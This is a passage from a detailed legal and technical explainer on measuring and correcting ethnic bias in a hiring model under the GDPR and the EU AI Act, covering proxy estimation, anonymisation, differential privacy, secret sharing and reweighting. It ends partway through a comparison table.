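DUO's formula suited this method unusually well because it used only three characteristics. These form 160 combinations when the distance is known (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Counts by origin for each combination are thus enough to work out whom the formula affects. A model that reads whole CVs has no such short list, so the statistics office would have to match every applicant with its own records. It may lack the power or the staff to do this for a private company.

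If the office does the matching under its own legal powers and returns only totals, the company probably does not process sensitive data. If the office instead follows the company's instructions, it acts as a processor, and the company needs an exception to Article 9.

Rounding matters much more for 1,000 job applicants than for 248,650 students. Suppose 36 applicants belong to a minority and the model selects 14 of them, or 39%. Rounded to the nearest ten, the figures become 10 out of 40, or 25%. If the model had selected only seven, the office might not release the number. A large employer could avoid this by combining several years of applications.

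### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

Surnames and postcodes are easier to obtain than official statistics. The best-known method for combining them, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, comes from the United States. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and adjusts that share for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group)

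Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority and 40% to the majority, and that 3% of the country's minority population lives in the applicant's district, compared with 1% of the majority. Multiplying these shares gives 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for the minority and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for the majority. The probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is therefore 0.018/(0.018 + 0.004), or about 82%. This assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group, which is wrong if, for example, families from one region share both.

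The company can assign each applicant to the most likely group, or use the probabilities as weights and count this applicant as 0.82 of a minority applicant and 0.18 of a majority one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that both approaches can produce systematic errors that a larger sample does not remove. In their mortgage data, with location as the proxy for race, assigning people to groups generally exaggerated the disparity, while weighting tended to understate it.

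The recruiter's figures show why. The model selects 50% of the 800 majority applicants and 35% of the 200 minority applicants. Suppose that 200 applicants have surnames that are 70% likely to indicate the minority, and that the other 800 have surnames for which the probability is 7.5%. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right. The measured gap then depends on how the model came to disadvantage the minority:

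| How the model treats applicants | True gap | Gap after assigning people to the likeliest group | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection depends on ethnicity, whatever the surname | 15 points | 9.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Selection depends only on the type of surname | 15 points | 24 points | 15 points |

In the first case, minority applicants do worse than majority applicants with the same type of surname, for instance because the model reacts to their schools or languages. Weighting hides this difference because it treats everyone with the same type of surname alike. For each group, the error in the estimated selection rate is:

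estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance)/(group's share of applicants)

The covariance measures how group membership and selection vary together among people with the same type of surname. It averages −0.0146 for the minority, which makes up 20% of applicants, so the estimate is 42.3% instead of 35%, or 7.3 percentage points too high. In the second case the covariance is zero, so weighting gives the right answer.

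The company cannot tell which case it is in without knowing some applicants' ethnicity. In the first case, it sees only that the model selected 79 of the 200 applicants with minority-type surnames and 391 of the other 800. Those numbers are compatible with any gap from 47 percentage points against the minority to 28 in its favour. Kallus, Mao and Zhou later developed ways to calculate such ranges, which reflect the real uncertainty but are often too wide to be useful. McCartan and colleagues proposed a correction that gives a single estimate. It assumes that a surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same ethnicity who live in the same place and share other known characteristics. That assumption may be reasonable for tax data, but a hiring model's decisions can depend on the surname itself.

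There is no general accuracy figure for Europe. The American method uses census tables that show how people with each common surname describe their race. Several EU countries, including France, do not ask about ethnicity in their censuses. Accuracy also varies between groups. Computable reports that DUO's checks especially affected students with Turkish, Moroccan or Antillean backgrounds. Surnames identify many Turkish and Moroccan families but are less reliable for Antillean families, many of whom have European surnames.

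A rough comparison of the methods in the DUO case shows that names and postcodes correctly indicated bias but were a poor guide to its size. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) acknowledged that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to receive visits, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Official statistics broadly confirmed the journalists' finding that students with a migration background were strongly overrepresented among those who objected to DUO's decisions. The ministry had the impression that the bias was even stronger than PwC's postcode study had suggested, though the two studies used different methods.

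Such estimates also count as sensitive data, so a company that uses them still needs to rely on Article 4a or another exception. Applicants may well prefer a questionnaire they can decline over estimates made without their knowledge, although the company could argue that estimates are less intrusive.

### Anonymised records

The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, so a company could keep and share them freely. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain when data count as anonymous. They are still a draft, on which the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October. Data are anonymous if they meet three criteria:

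- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a particular person. Conclusions about the population at large do not count.

Data that fail one of these tests may still be anonymous if a closer examination shows that nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify anyone. The answer can depend on who holds the data. A table without names may be anonymous for an independent institute but not for the recruiter, which still has the original applications and can match them to the table.

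Small groups tend to fail the first criterion. Suppose that the recruiter removes the names but keeps ethnicity, sex, three age bands and 20 districts. Each ethnic group then has 120 possible combinations of the other characteristics. If applicants are spread evenly, the number who share their combination with nobody else in their group is roughly:

| Size of ethnic group | Applicants with a unique record | Share of the group |
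|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 38 | 19% |
| 20 | 17 | 85% |

A colleague who knows an applicant's sex, age and district, and that she belongs to the smallest group, could probably find her record and see how the model rated her. Under the draft guidelines, a data set is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. So if a few minority applicants can be identified, the whole table falls under the GDPR unless the company separates their records from the rest. If the company deletes those records instead, it loses data on the people it wanted to check for bias against.

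Totals are safer, but combining totals for small groups can reveal one person's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in all, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures knows that the sixth earns €70,000. The recruiter could make the same mistake by reporting 12 selections among 40 minority applicants on Monday and 12 among 41 on Tuesday. Staff who know who applied late would learn that this person belongs to a minority and was not selected.

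The guidelines also warn that AI agents are making re-identification easier. A contract that forbids recipients from identifying anyone helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

Anonymising data counts as processing, so a company that starts with sensitive data needs an exception to Article 9 for this step too. The EDPB presumes that the exception for the original processing also covers the anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purpose. That would not help a recruiter who holds disability data only to arrange support at interviews. Relying on Article 4a seems circular, because its exception is unavailable if anonymised data would be enough. A sensible reading is that this condition, in point (a), refers to anonymised data that the company can obtain without first collecting sensitive data, for instance from a statistics office.

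### Synthetic records

A synthetic data generator learns patterns in real records and produces artificial records that resemble them. Whether the artificial records contain the original bias depends on which patterns the generator learns.

Suppose the recruiter trains a generator on records that include ethnicity and the model's decision. A crude generator might learn only that 20% of applicants belong to the minority and that the model selects 47% of all applicants. Its artificial records would then show a selection rate of about 47% for both groups, without the 15-point gap. A good generator would reproduce the gap, but the recruiter could have measured it directly in the real records. If those records did not include ethnicity, the generator could not reliably add it.

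The company could also generate artificial applications and run them through its model. This would show how the model treats new inputs, but only if the generator reproduces the proxies. If minority applicants in the artificial data do not live in the same districts or attend the same schools as real ones, these proxies no longer distinguish them from other applicants, and the model appears fair. The connections are particularly difficult to reproduce for small groups, because the generator has few examples to learn from.

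Generating more artificial records does not add evidence. In the earlier example, the model selected seven of 20 minority applicants, which is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. A generator trained on those 20 people could produce 10,000 records with a selection rate of 35%, and a standard calculation would give a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the real uncertainty would be as large as before.

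Synthetic data can also reveal information about the people in the original records. The EDPB explains that someone who already knows a few facts about a person can use them to query synthetic data and learn more, which may breach the No Inference criterion. People with a rare combination of characteristics are at greater risk, because a generator may copy that combination almost exactly.

Developers often check whether synthetic data leaks personal information by measuring how close the artificial records are to the real ones. Yao, Krčo and colleagues tested such checks in *The DCR Delusion* (2025), using several data sets and types of generator. They found that synthetic data passing the checks was still highly vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the training data contained only Roma applicants, membership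 alone would reveal a person's ethnicity. Differential privacy can limit such leaks, but it adds noise.

Synthetic data are therefore useful for trying out test software or showing outsiders how a test works. They are weak evidence that a model is fair to a small group unless someone has compared them with real data from that group.

### Methods that need no group labels

Some methods avoid the question of who belongs to which group. One trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off part of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone, whereas this method minimises the average error of the worst-off subset of a given size:

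minimise over models: the largest average error in any subset containing at least a share α of the people

If α is 20%, this limits the error rate for every group that makes up at least a fifth of the applicants, including groups nobody has thought of.

However, the limit can be far above the group's actual error rate. Suppose a model misjudges 80 of 800 majority applicants and 60 of 200 minority applicants. The worst-off 200 people then include all 140 who were misjudged, most of them from the majority, so their error rate is 70%. The method guarantees only that the minority's error rate is at most 70%, when it is actually 30%. Holstege and colleagues note that such methods do not always satisfy the usual metrics for comparing groups.

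Errors in the labels cause a more serious problem. If past managers rejected qualified minority applicants, a model that recommends similar applicants appears to be making mistakes. Training that focuses on the largest errors may then make the model copy the managers' prejudice more closely.

Researchers can use clustering to look for bias in a finished system. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested this method on DUO's formula. Their program starts with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most into two clusters of similar students. Here, the measure was whether the formula classified a student as high risk. The researchers used 80% of the data to form the clusters and the remaining 20% to test the differences between them, correcting for the number of comparisons.

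For the 214,599 students of 2014 whom the formula had placed in a known risk category, the program found three clusters. The researchers then used the official statistics to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

| Students in cluster | Classified as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
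| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students in the high-risk cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The program had no information about origin, yet it found a group in which students with a non-European background were heavily overrepresented. This is encouraging, but the program formed its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO's formula used, so it was bound to find something close to the formula's rules. Only the official statistics showed that these rules affected students with a migration background.

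The clusters also matched the group poorly. Most students in the high-risk cluster had a Dutch or European background, and judging by the figures, only about a third of students with a non-European background were in it. A group whose members have little else in common, such as gay applicants, might be spread across all the clusters, so clustering might not reveal bias against them. The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes between 5,000 and 30,000 students, but the recruiter has only 1,000 applicants.

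Article 9 does not apply to clustering if the company uses only ordinary data and does not label individuals by their likely ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues present clustering as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination. The recruiter could use it to find groups of applicants with unexpectedly low scores, and then examine which features caused the low scores.

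### What a provider should be able to show

A provider that relies on Article 4a has to record why other data were not enough. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) links strict necessity to proportionality, purpose limitation and accountability. A general statement that substitutes are unreliable would therefore be a poor record. The provider should name the group and the size of the gap it needs to detect, and explain why each realistic substitute would miss that gap.

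In the example above, weighting by surname turned a real gap of 15 points into 5.9, so if the recruiter is looking for gaps of more than ten points, it could miss this one. Such an error would be good evidence against using surnames, but the recruiter can discover it only by comparing the estimates with some applicants' actual ethnicity. In *Fairness versus Privacy*, Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet argue more generally that researchers have studied substitutes for sensitive data too little, and need controlled access to sensitive data to validate them.

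A company should not have to collect everyone's ethnicity to show that it needs the data. It can reduce this problem by using a published validation from a similar population, or by asking a small number of volunteers who are not job applicants for their ethnicity.

For the other substitutes, the record could include:

- the statistics office's reply on whether it can match the applicants, which categories it holds and how small a group it will report on
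- the number of people from the relevant group who would remain in an anonymised data set after the removal of identifiable records
- the real data from which a synthetic data generator learned, and whether a known gap survived in its output
- the results of any clustering, with an explanation of why they do not answer the question about the named group.

The amount of evidence should depend on the characteristic. Surnames and postcodes reveal almost nothing about sexual orientation, and few official registers record it, so a short explanation may be enough. A large Dutch public body testing for bias by country of origin would find it hard to explain why it had not approached Statistics Netherlands first.

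If a substitute method finds a problem, sensitive data may be unnecessary, at least for now. For example, if clustering shows that the model gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts, and location is irrelevant to the job, the recruiter can remove location from the model's inputs without asking anyone about ethnicity. Finding no problem is much less informative, because most of these methods can miss a large gap.

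## Protecting sensitive data while a bias test is run

Suppose the recruiter has tried the substitutes, recorded why they fall short, and now needs its 1,000 applicants' real answers about their ethnicity. An analyst might look up a neighbour's answer, a hacker might copy the file, or a reader of the published results might work out one person's answer from the totals. No single technique prevents all of these leaks, so a company usually has to combine several.

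### Pseudonymisation and separate storage

Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, which Lexgo's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on pseudonymisation* quotes, data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information. The controller must keep that information separately and protect it. The recruiter could proceed as follows:

1. An employee outside the hiring department gives each applicant a random code and keeps the list that links codes to names.
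2. The same employee replaces the names in the table of hiring decisions with the codes.
3. Applicants state their ethnicity on a form that carries only their code.
4. An analyst, who never sees the list, joins the two tables by code and counts the applicants and selections in each group.
5. The company deletes the answers and the list as soon as the test no longer needs them.

The company can use a secret key to calculate each code from the applicant's email address, instead of keeping a list. A standard scrambling formula without a key would offer little protection, because anyone with the applicants' addresses could calculate the same codes and match them.

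This procedure protects applicants if someone steals one of the files or if the analyst is curious. It does not protect them from someone who obtains both the answers and the list, or who recognises an applicant from an unusual combination of details. The analyst's table should therefore contain only the code, the group and the decision.

Pseudonymisation helps the recruiter meet point (b) of Article 4a, and separate storage helps with the access limits in point (c). Pseudonymisation needs no separate legal basis, according to the EDPB's summary of its guidelines on the subject (2025), but pseudonymised data are still personal data for the company. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation tell controllers not to call data "anonymous" while people remain identifiable, so the recruiter's form should not promise an anonymous survey.

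### A recipient who cannot identify anyone

Someone who receives the coded records without the list may be unable to identify any applicant. The CJEU considered this situation in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling them it would. After several of them complained, the EDPS found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them.

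The CJEU held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data are not personal for that recipient. However, the Court assessed the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people from the SRB's own position when it collected their comments. The SRB therefore had to tell the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

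The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. Before the judgment, the EDPB had taken the stricter view that pseudonymised data remain personal even when another party keeps the additional information. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that after the judgment, the EDPB consulted 115 participants at an event in December 2025 as it continued work on the guidelines.

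The ruling's effect depends on the recipient's role. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the GDPR applies to the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. In another example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. The agency must treat the records as personal data because the retailer can identify the customers. The same applies to an auditor that tests the recruiter's model on the recruiter's instructions. The GDPR also applies to an independent institute that cannot identify the applicants itself if it is likely to pass the records to someone who can.

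The ruling probably does not free the recruiter from point (d) of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which forbids it to give other parties access to the sensitive data. Point (b) already requires pseudonymisation, so if pseudonymising the records were enough to escape the prohibition, point (d) would hardly ever apply to a company that had complied with point (b). The CJEU's reasoning about the duty to inform also suggests that the recruiter's obligations depend on what the recruiter knows. An independent institute might therefore receive the records without falling under the GDPR, and the recruiter might still breach Article 4a by sending them.

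### A trusted third party

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017) that a trusted third party hold people's protected characteristics, so that the company building the model never has to see them. In the version Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet describe, the third party also runs the bias analysis on its own premises and shares only the results.

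This can comply with point (d) if applicants give their answers directly to the third party and the recruiter sends it only their codes and the hiring decisions. The recruiter probably cannot pass on answers that it has collected itself. The decisions are ordinary personal data, which point (d) does not cover, but the recruiter must still follow the GDPR's usual rules when it shares them. Like an outside auditor, the third party needs its own exception to Article 9, such as applicants' consent, unless it works on the recruiter's instructions as a processor.

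*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón, Veale and colleagues, 2018) raises two practical objections to using a third party to test for bias. People still have to trust one organisation with their sensitive data, and someone may steal its files. The company may also have to show the third party a model it regards as a trade secret. The company can avoid the second problem by sending only its decisions, but the third party then cannot check that the model produced them.

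### Secure multi-party computation

With secure multi-party computation, nobody needs to hold the answers in readable form. In the method proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues, each person splits their answer into two numbers and sends one to the company and the other to a regulator. Neither organisation can work out the answer from its number alone, but together they can calculate totals.

Suppose three selected applicants report whether they belong to the minority, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the regulator. Each then subtracts that number from their answer, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the result to the recruiter:

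| Applicant | True answer | Number sent to the regulator | Number sent to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Total, without the hundreds | 2 | 74 | 28 |

The regulator's numbers add up to 174 and the recruiter's to 128. Both drop the hundreds, which leaves 74 and 28. When they add these two totals and drop the hundreds again, they get 2, the number of minority applicants. The recruiter cannot tell from the number 64 whether applicant A answered yes or no, because the random subtraction makes every number from 0 to 99 equally likely in either case. Kilbertus and colleagues use the same method with 2⁶⁴ possible values instead of 100.

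For the whole hiring round, the recruiter tells the regulator which codes belong to selected applicants. The two organisations then calculate that 70 of the 470 selected applicants and 130 of the 530 rejected ones belong to the minority. If the company also wants to keep its model secret, the two organisations have to multiply hidden numbers as well as add them, which takes much more computation.

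Checking a model is fast. Kilbertus and colleagues tested their method on a laptop with five data sets of 512 to 65,536 people. Checking whether a model's selection rates were close enough took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds. Training a model to meet that requirement took between one minute and nearly two hours. These times exclude calculations that the parties can do in advance.

The method can also show whether a company tested one model but used another. During the test, the regulator receives a digital fingerprint of the model but cannot reconstruct the model from it. If a rejected applicant later challenges a decision, the two organisations check whether the model now in use has the same fingerprint and produces the same result. An auditor who receives only totals from the company cannot make this check.

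The main weakness is that the recruiter and the regulator could combine their numbers and read every answer. The proof of privacy applies only if they do not do this and both follow the agreed steps. A regulator is therefore a better partner than a consultancy that depends on the recruiter's fees, though few employers will find a regulator with time to help.

The regulator gets its numbers from the applicants and cannot read anyone's ethnicity from them, so it is hard to argue that another party has "accessed" the sensitive data. On a stricter reading, the numbers are encrypted sensitive data, and point (d) also prohibits transmission. The EDPB says in its draft guidelines that encryption is not anonymisation, because it is reversible. It asks whether a recipient could realistically decrypt the data. The regulator could not do so without the recruiter's numbers, however much computing power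 it had. The method therefore seems compatible with point (d) if the two organisations are truly independent, but this is untested.

The recruiter still needs to rely on Article 4a even though it cannot read any of the answers. It decides why and how to process the data, and the EDPB cites a CJEU ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data.

### Differential privacy for published results

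Secret sharing hides the answers but not the result. As the report of 12 selections among 40 and then 41 minority applicants showed, two accurate totals can reveal one person's ethnicity and outcome. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to what a company publishes. A calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

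Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

One person's data can therefore make any result at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose a colleague knows the outcome of every minority applicant but one, and thinks this one is equally likely to have been selected or rejected. An exact total would reveal the applicant's outcome. With a total published at ε = 1, the colleague can be at most 73% sure of it, and at ε = 0.1 at most 52%.

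The recruiter could publish the size of each group exactly and add noise only to the number selected. One person's outcome changes that number by at most one. It is then enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to e^(−ε|x|). The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε people, or 1.4 people at ε = 1. Dividing by the size of the group gives its effect on the selection rate, which can be compared with the ordinary sampling error:

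| Minority applicants | ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 0.1 | 7 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 1 | 7 points | 10.7 points |

With 200 minority applicants and ε = 1, the noise has little effect. It changes the count by at most three people in 95% of cases, so the published rate would usually be between 33.5% and 36.5% instead of exactly 35%. At ε = 0.1 the range is 20% to 50%, so the noise could hide the whole gap between the minority and the majority. For a group of 20 people, the range is that wide even at ε = 1. The noise therefore distorts the rates of small groups most, and members of these groups are also the easiest to recognise.

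The exact group sizes would still reveal that the person who applied on Tuesday belongs to the minority, although no longer whether the company selected that person. To protect ethnicity as well, the recruiter could instead publish noisy counts of the applicants selected and rejected in each group. Moving one person from one group to another changes two of these counts, so each needs twice as much noise. For 200 minority applicants at ε = 1, the error in the selection rate rises from 0.7 to about 1.0 percentage points, which seems a small loss of accuracy for the added protection.

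Each additional result about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the recruiter publishes four tables about one hiring round at ε = 1 each, the total ε is 4. The values do not add up across rounds with different applicants, so a vendor could combine noisy totals from five rounds with 40 minority applicants each, and the noise would add only about 1.6 percentage points of error to the minority's selection rate.

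Differential privacy does not hide patterns across a whole group, which a useful bias test has to reveal. If the model rejected all 200 minority applicants, the published count of those selected would be close to zero, and anyone who knew that an applicant belonged to the group could guess that person's result.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a value for ε. Differential privacy does fit one of the EDPB's draft tests for anonymity, which is whether someone could draw the same conclusion about a person from a version of the data without that person's record. Adding noise also counts towards the privacy measures in point (b) and makes it safer for an employer to send totals to its vendor. The recruiter can still use the exact figures internally to decide whether to change its model.

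### Randomised answers

The noise described above protects applicants from readers of the results, but the company must first collect everyone's true answer. Applicants who do not trust the company can instead have a program on the form add noise to their answers. The program reports the applicant's true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other group otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the truth with probability 0.731, so nobody who sees the answer "minority" can be sure that it is true.

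Applied to the recruiter's 1,000 applicants, this produces on average:

| | True figures | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 200 | 361 |
| Minority applicants selected | 70 (35%) | 159 (44%) |
| Majority applicants | 800 | 639 |
| Majority applicants selected | 400 (50%) | 311 (49%) |

The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 5, because more than half of the people reported as minority applicants actually belong to the majority. The company can correct for this because it knows how often the program reports the wrong group:

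true number = (reported number − 0.269 × everyone counted)/(0.731 − 0.269)

For all applicants, this gives (361 − 269)/0.462, or about 200 minority members. For the 470 selected applicants, it gives (159 − 126)/0.462, or about 70 with unrounded inputs. Repeating the calculation for the majority recovers the 15-point gap.

The correction makes the estimated gap right on average but does not restore its precision. The standard error of the gap rises from 3.8 points to about 10.3, so a true gap of 15 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The recruiter would need about 1,900 applicants for that gap to equal two standard errors, and about 7,400 to regain the original precision. At the same ε, noise on the totals added less than one point of error. Randomised answers add much more error because every answer has its own noise.

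Randomised answers are probably still sensitive data. A person whose recorded answer is "minority" has about a 40% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with 20% for applicants in general. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU applied Article 9 whether or not the information was correct. The recruiter should therefore treat randomisation as a safeguard under point (b), not as a way around the ban. It is most useful when a company has many thousands of applicants, or when few would answer without it.

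### How LinkedIn measures bias by ethnicity

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn combines several of these techniques to measure ethnic bias in systems that rank members and recommend content in the United States. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and they differ from other members. When LinkedIn corrected the survey results statistically, they showed the direction of a bias but not its size. The company therefore estimates ethnicity from surnames and locations with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, using six official US categories, and adds the survey answers.

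Two teams in the company share the work. The testing team holds the ethnicity data, and the product team holds the results of the system under test. A measurement runs as follows:

1. The testing team randomises the survey answers at ε = 4.5, which leaves about 95% of them unchanged. It also slightly lowers probabilities above 82.5%, so that nobody can recognise a survey answer by its certainty.
2. Both teams encrypt the member numbers, each with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference to the result, so they can match the same member in both data sets without showing each other their lists. The product team shuffles the testing team's records, and the testing team deletes the encrypted member numbers after matching.
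3. The product team encrypts its test results with a method that allows others to add them up without decrypting them. The testing team weights each result by the probability that the member belongs to a given group and calculates the encrypted totals.
4. The testing team multiplies the two totals needed for each group's average by the same random number. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other. If the totals were 70 and 200 and the random number was 913, it would see 63,910 and 182,600, which still give 35%.
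5. The teams delete all data about individual members and the encryption keys.

The teams estimate sampling error by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the encrypted records. In a trial with artificial data, the encrypted calculations gave results within 0.0003 of the known answers. LinkedIn had outlined the system in 2024, but its demonstrations at that time left out the encrypted arithmetic.

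Osoba and colleagues classified two systems as having low bias. The first ranks members, and they found no sign that it wrongly ranked Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, above or below others in the top six places. The second recommends items, and the confidence intervals for the quality of its recommendations overlapped for all six groups.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. If the recruiter's model selected 41% of minority applicants and 50% of the majority, the two 95% intervals would overlap slightly even though the gap would be 2.3 standard errors. Surname estimates can also understate a gap, and LinkedIn's intervals do not include the uncertainty in those estimates. In the recommendation test, every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test population.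 This is probably because LinkedIn left out people outside the US and residents of some US states, so the members it tested were not typical of the system's users.

At ε = 4.5, one person's true answer can make a reported answer 90 times as likely, which Osoba and colleagues acknowledge is weak protection by itself. LinkedIn also relies on the encryption, prompt deletion, minimum group sizes and legal approval. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members have to trust its internal controls.

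Under Article 4a, however, keeping the work inside one company is an advantage, because the teams do not pass sensitive data to another party. Osoba and colleagues mention two comparable systems, at Airbnb and Meta, that involve outside organisations. Airbnb measures differences in how often hosts accept bookings, and Meta measures how it delivers advertisements. A European company that copied either design would have to show that the outside organisation never gained access to sensitive data.

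The method of estimating ethnicity would be harder to use in Europe than the encryption. It relies on categories that American institutions widely share, while migration background, religion, Roma origin and African descent vary in importance across the EU. A European company could use the same protocol with applicants' own answers instead of estimates, but it would still have to choose the categories.

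Osoba and colleagues give no total cost, but they say the hardest part was testing and debugging the exchange between the teams, which cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable program run by one party. A platform with millions of members can spread that cost over many tests. For an employer with 1,000 applicants, the effort seems out of proportion when an analyst could join two coded tables and delete them the same day. Point (b) calls for state-of-the-art measures without mentioning cost, but Article 4a also refers to "appropriate safeguards", which leaves room to consider how much data a company holds and for how long. A small employer should be able to defend the simpler method if it keeps the list of names separate, limits access to one or two people and adds noise to any figures it publishes.

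## Correcting bias, and which corrections are lawful

Suppose the recruiter's test confirms that its model selects 50% of majority applicants and 35% of minority applicants. Article 10(2)(g) of the AI Act will require appropriate measures against such a bias, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Developers can change the training data, the training objective, or the way the company uses the model's scores to make decisions.

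How much the company has to correct depends on the fairness metric. To invite 47% of each group without inviting more people overall, it would have to invite 24 more minority applicants and 24 fewer majority applicants. To give qualified people in both groups the same chance of an invitation, it would have to invite only about two more qualified minority applicants.

### Changing the training data

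Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. Suppose that 1,000 old applications show the same pattern as the hiring round, so that past managers approved 400 of 800 majority applicants and 70 of 200 minority applicants. The standard formula gives each record this weight:

weight = (size of the group × number of people with that outcome)/(all people × number in the group with that outcome)

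For approved minority applicants, the weight is (200 × 470)/(1,000 × 70), or about 1.34. A mistake about one of them therefore counts 1.34 times as much during training as it would without weighting.

| Old applications | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, approved | 400 | 0.94 | 376 |
| Majority, rejected | 400 | 1.06 | 424 |
| Minority, approved | 70 | 1.34 | 94 |
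| Minority, rejected | 130 | 0.82 | 106 |

In the weighted data, managers approved 47% of each group, so ethnicity no longer predicts approval. The model's own selection rates should move closer together, but the formula does not guarantee equal rates, particularly if new applicants differ from the old ones.

Reweighting also can't identify the people whom managers wrongly rejected. It gives more weight to the 70 minority applicants whom managers approved. If managers approved minority applicants only when they had degrees from famous universities, the new model may select more people with such degrees and continue to reject the rest.

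A cruder method, oversampling, copies records from the smaller group. If the company counted each minority applicant four times, the two groups would be the same size, but the overall approval rate in the data would fall from 47% to 42.5%. The model would then tend to give everyone lower scores. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues warn in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) that such side effects can distort later decisions if developers do not account for them.

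The company needs each former applicant's ethnicity to calculate the weights, but it does not need a new applicant's ethnicity to use the model. It can therefore delete the answers once it has tested the corrected model. It should delete the weights too, because a weight of 1.34 reveals that the person belongs to the minority.

This works less well for a model that the company keeps retraining. Ruohonen points out that the AI Act's deletion duty may be a problem for such systems. If the recruiter retrains its model every year, it must either collect new answers each time or rely on the earlier correction without being able to repeat it.

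### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Developers can instead add a penalty for a gap between groups:

minimise: error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

The number λ determines how much accuracy the company will give up for a smaller gap. The recruiter's model has an error rate of 21.4%, measured against staff assessments of 1,000 applicants, and a gap of 15 points. Suppose another model has an error rate of 23% and a gap of five points. At λ = 0.1, the existing model has the lower total, 22.9 against 23.5, but at λ = 0.5 the alternative does, with 25.5 against 28.9. Developers can also set a hard limit, known as a fairness constraint, and reject every model whose gap exceeds, say, five points.

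As with reweighting, the company needs to know each person's group during training but not when it ranks new applicants. The regulator and company in the encrypted protocol described earlier could train such a model without either reading anyone's ethnicity.

But the constraint does not determine how the model closes the gap. The model might stop marking down foreign degrees, which would be an improvement if those degrees are as good as domestic ones. It might also award points for a hobby that is common in the minority but irrelevant to the job. Weerts and colleagues argue that when base rates differ, any method that enforces equal selection rates or equal error rates must treat people with similar prospects differently, a result they call a "hidden" quota.

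### Changing the decisions

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate cut-off score, or threshold, for each group. If the company normally invites everyone with at least 60 points, it might invite minority applicants with at least 55 and majority applicants with at least 61. It can choose the thresholds so that the two groups' selection rates match exactly on its test data.

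Here the company needs to know the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it uses the system:

| Correction | Group needed in training | Group needed at every decision | Fit with the duty to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No | Good, until the company retrains |
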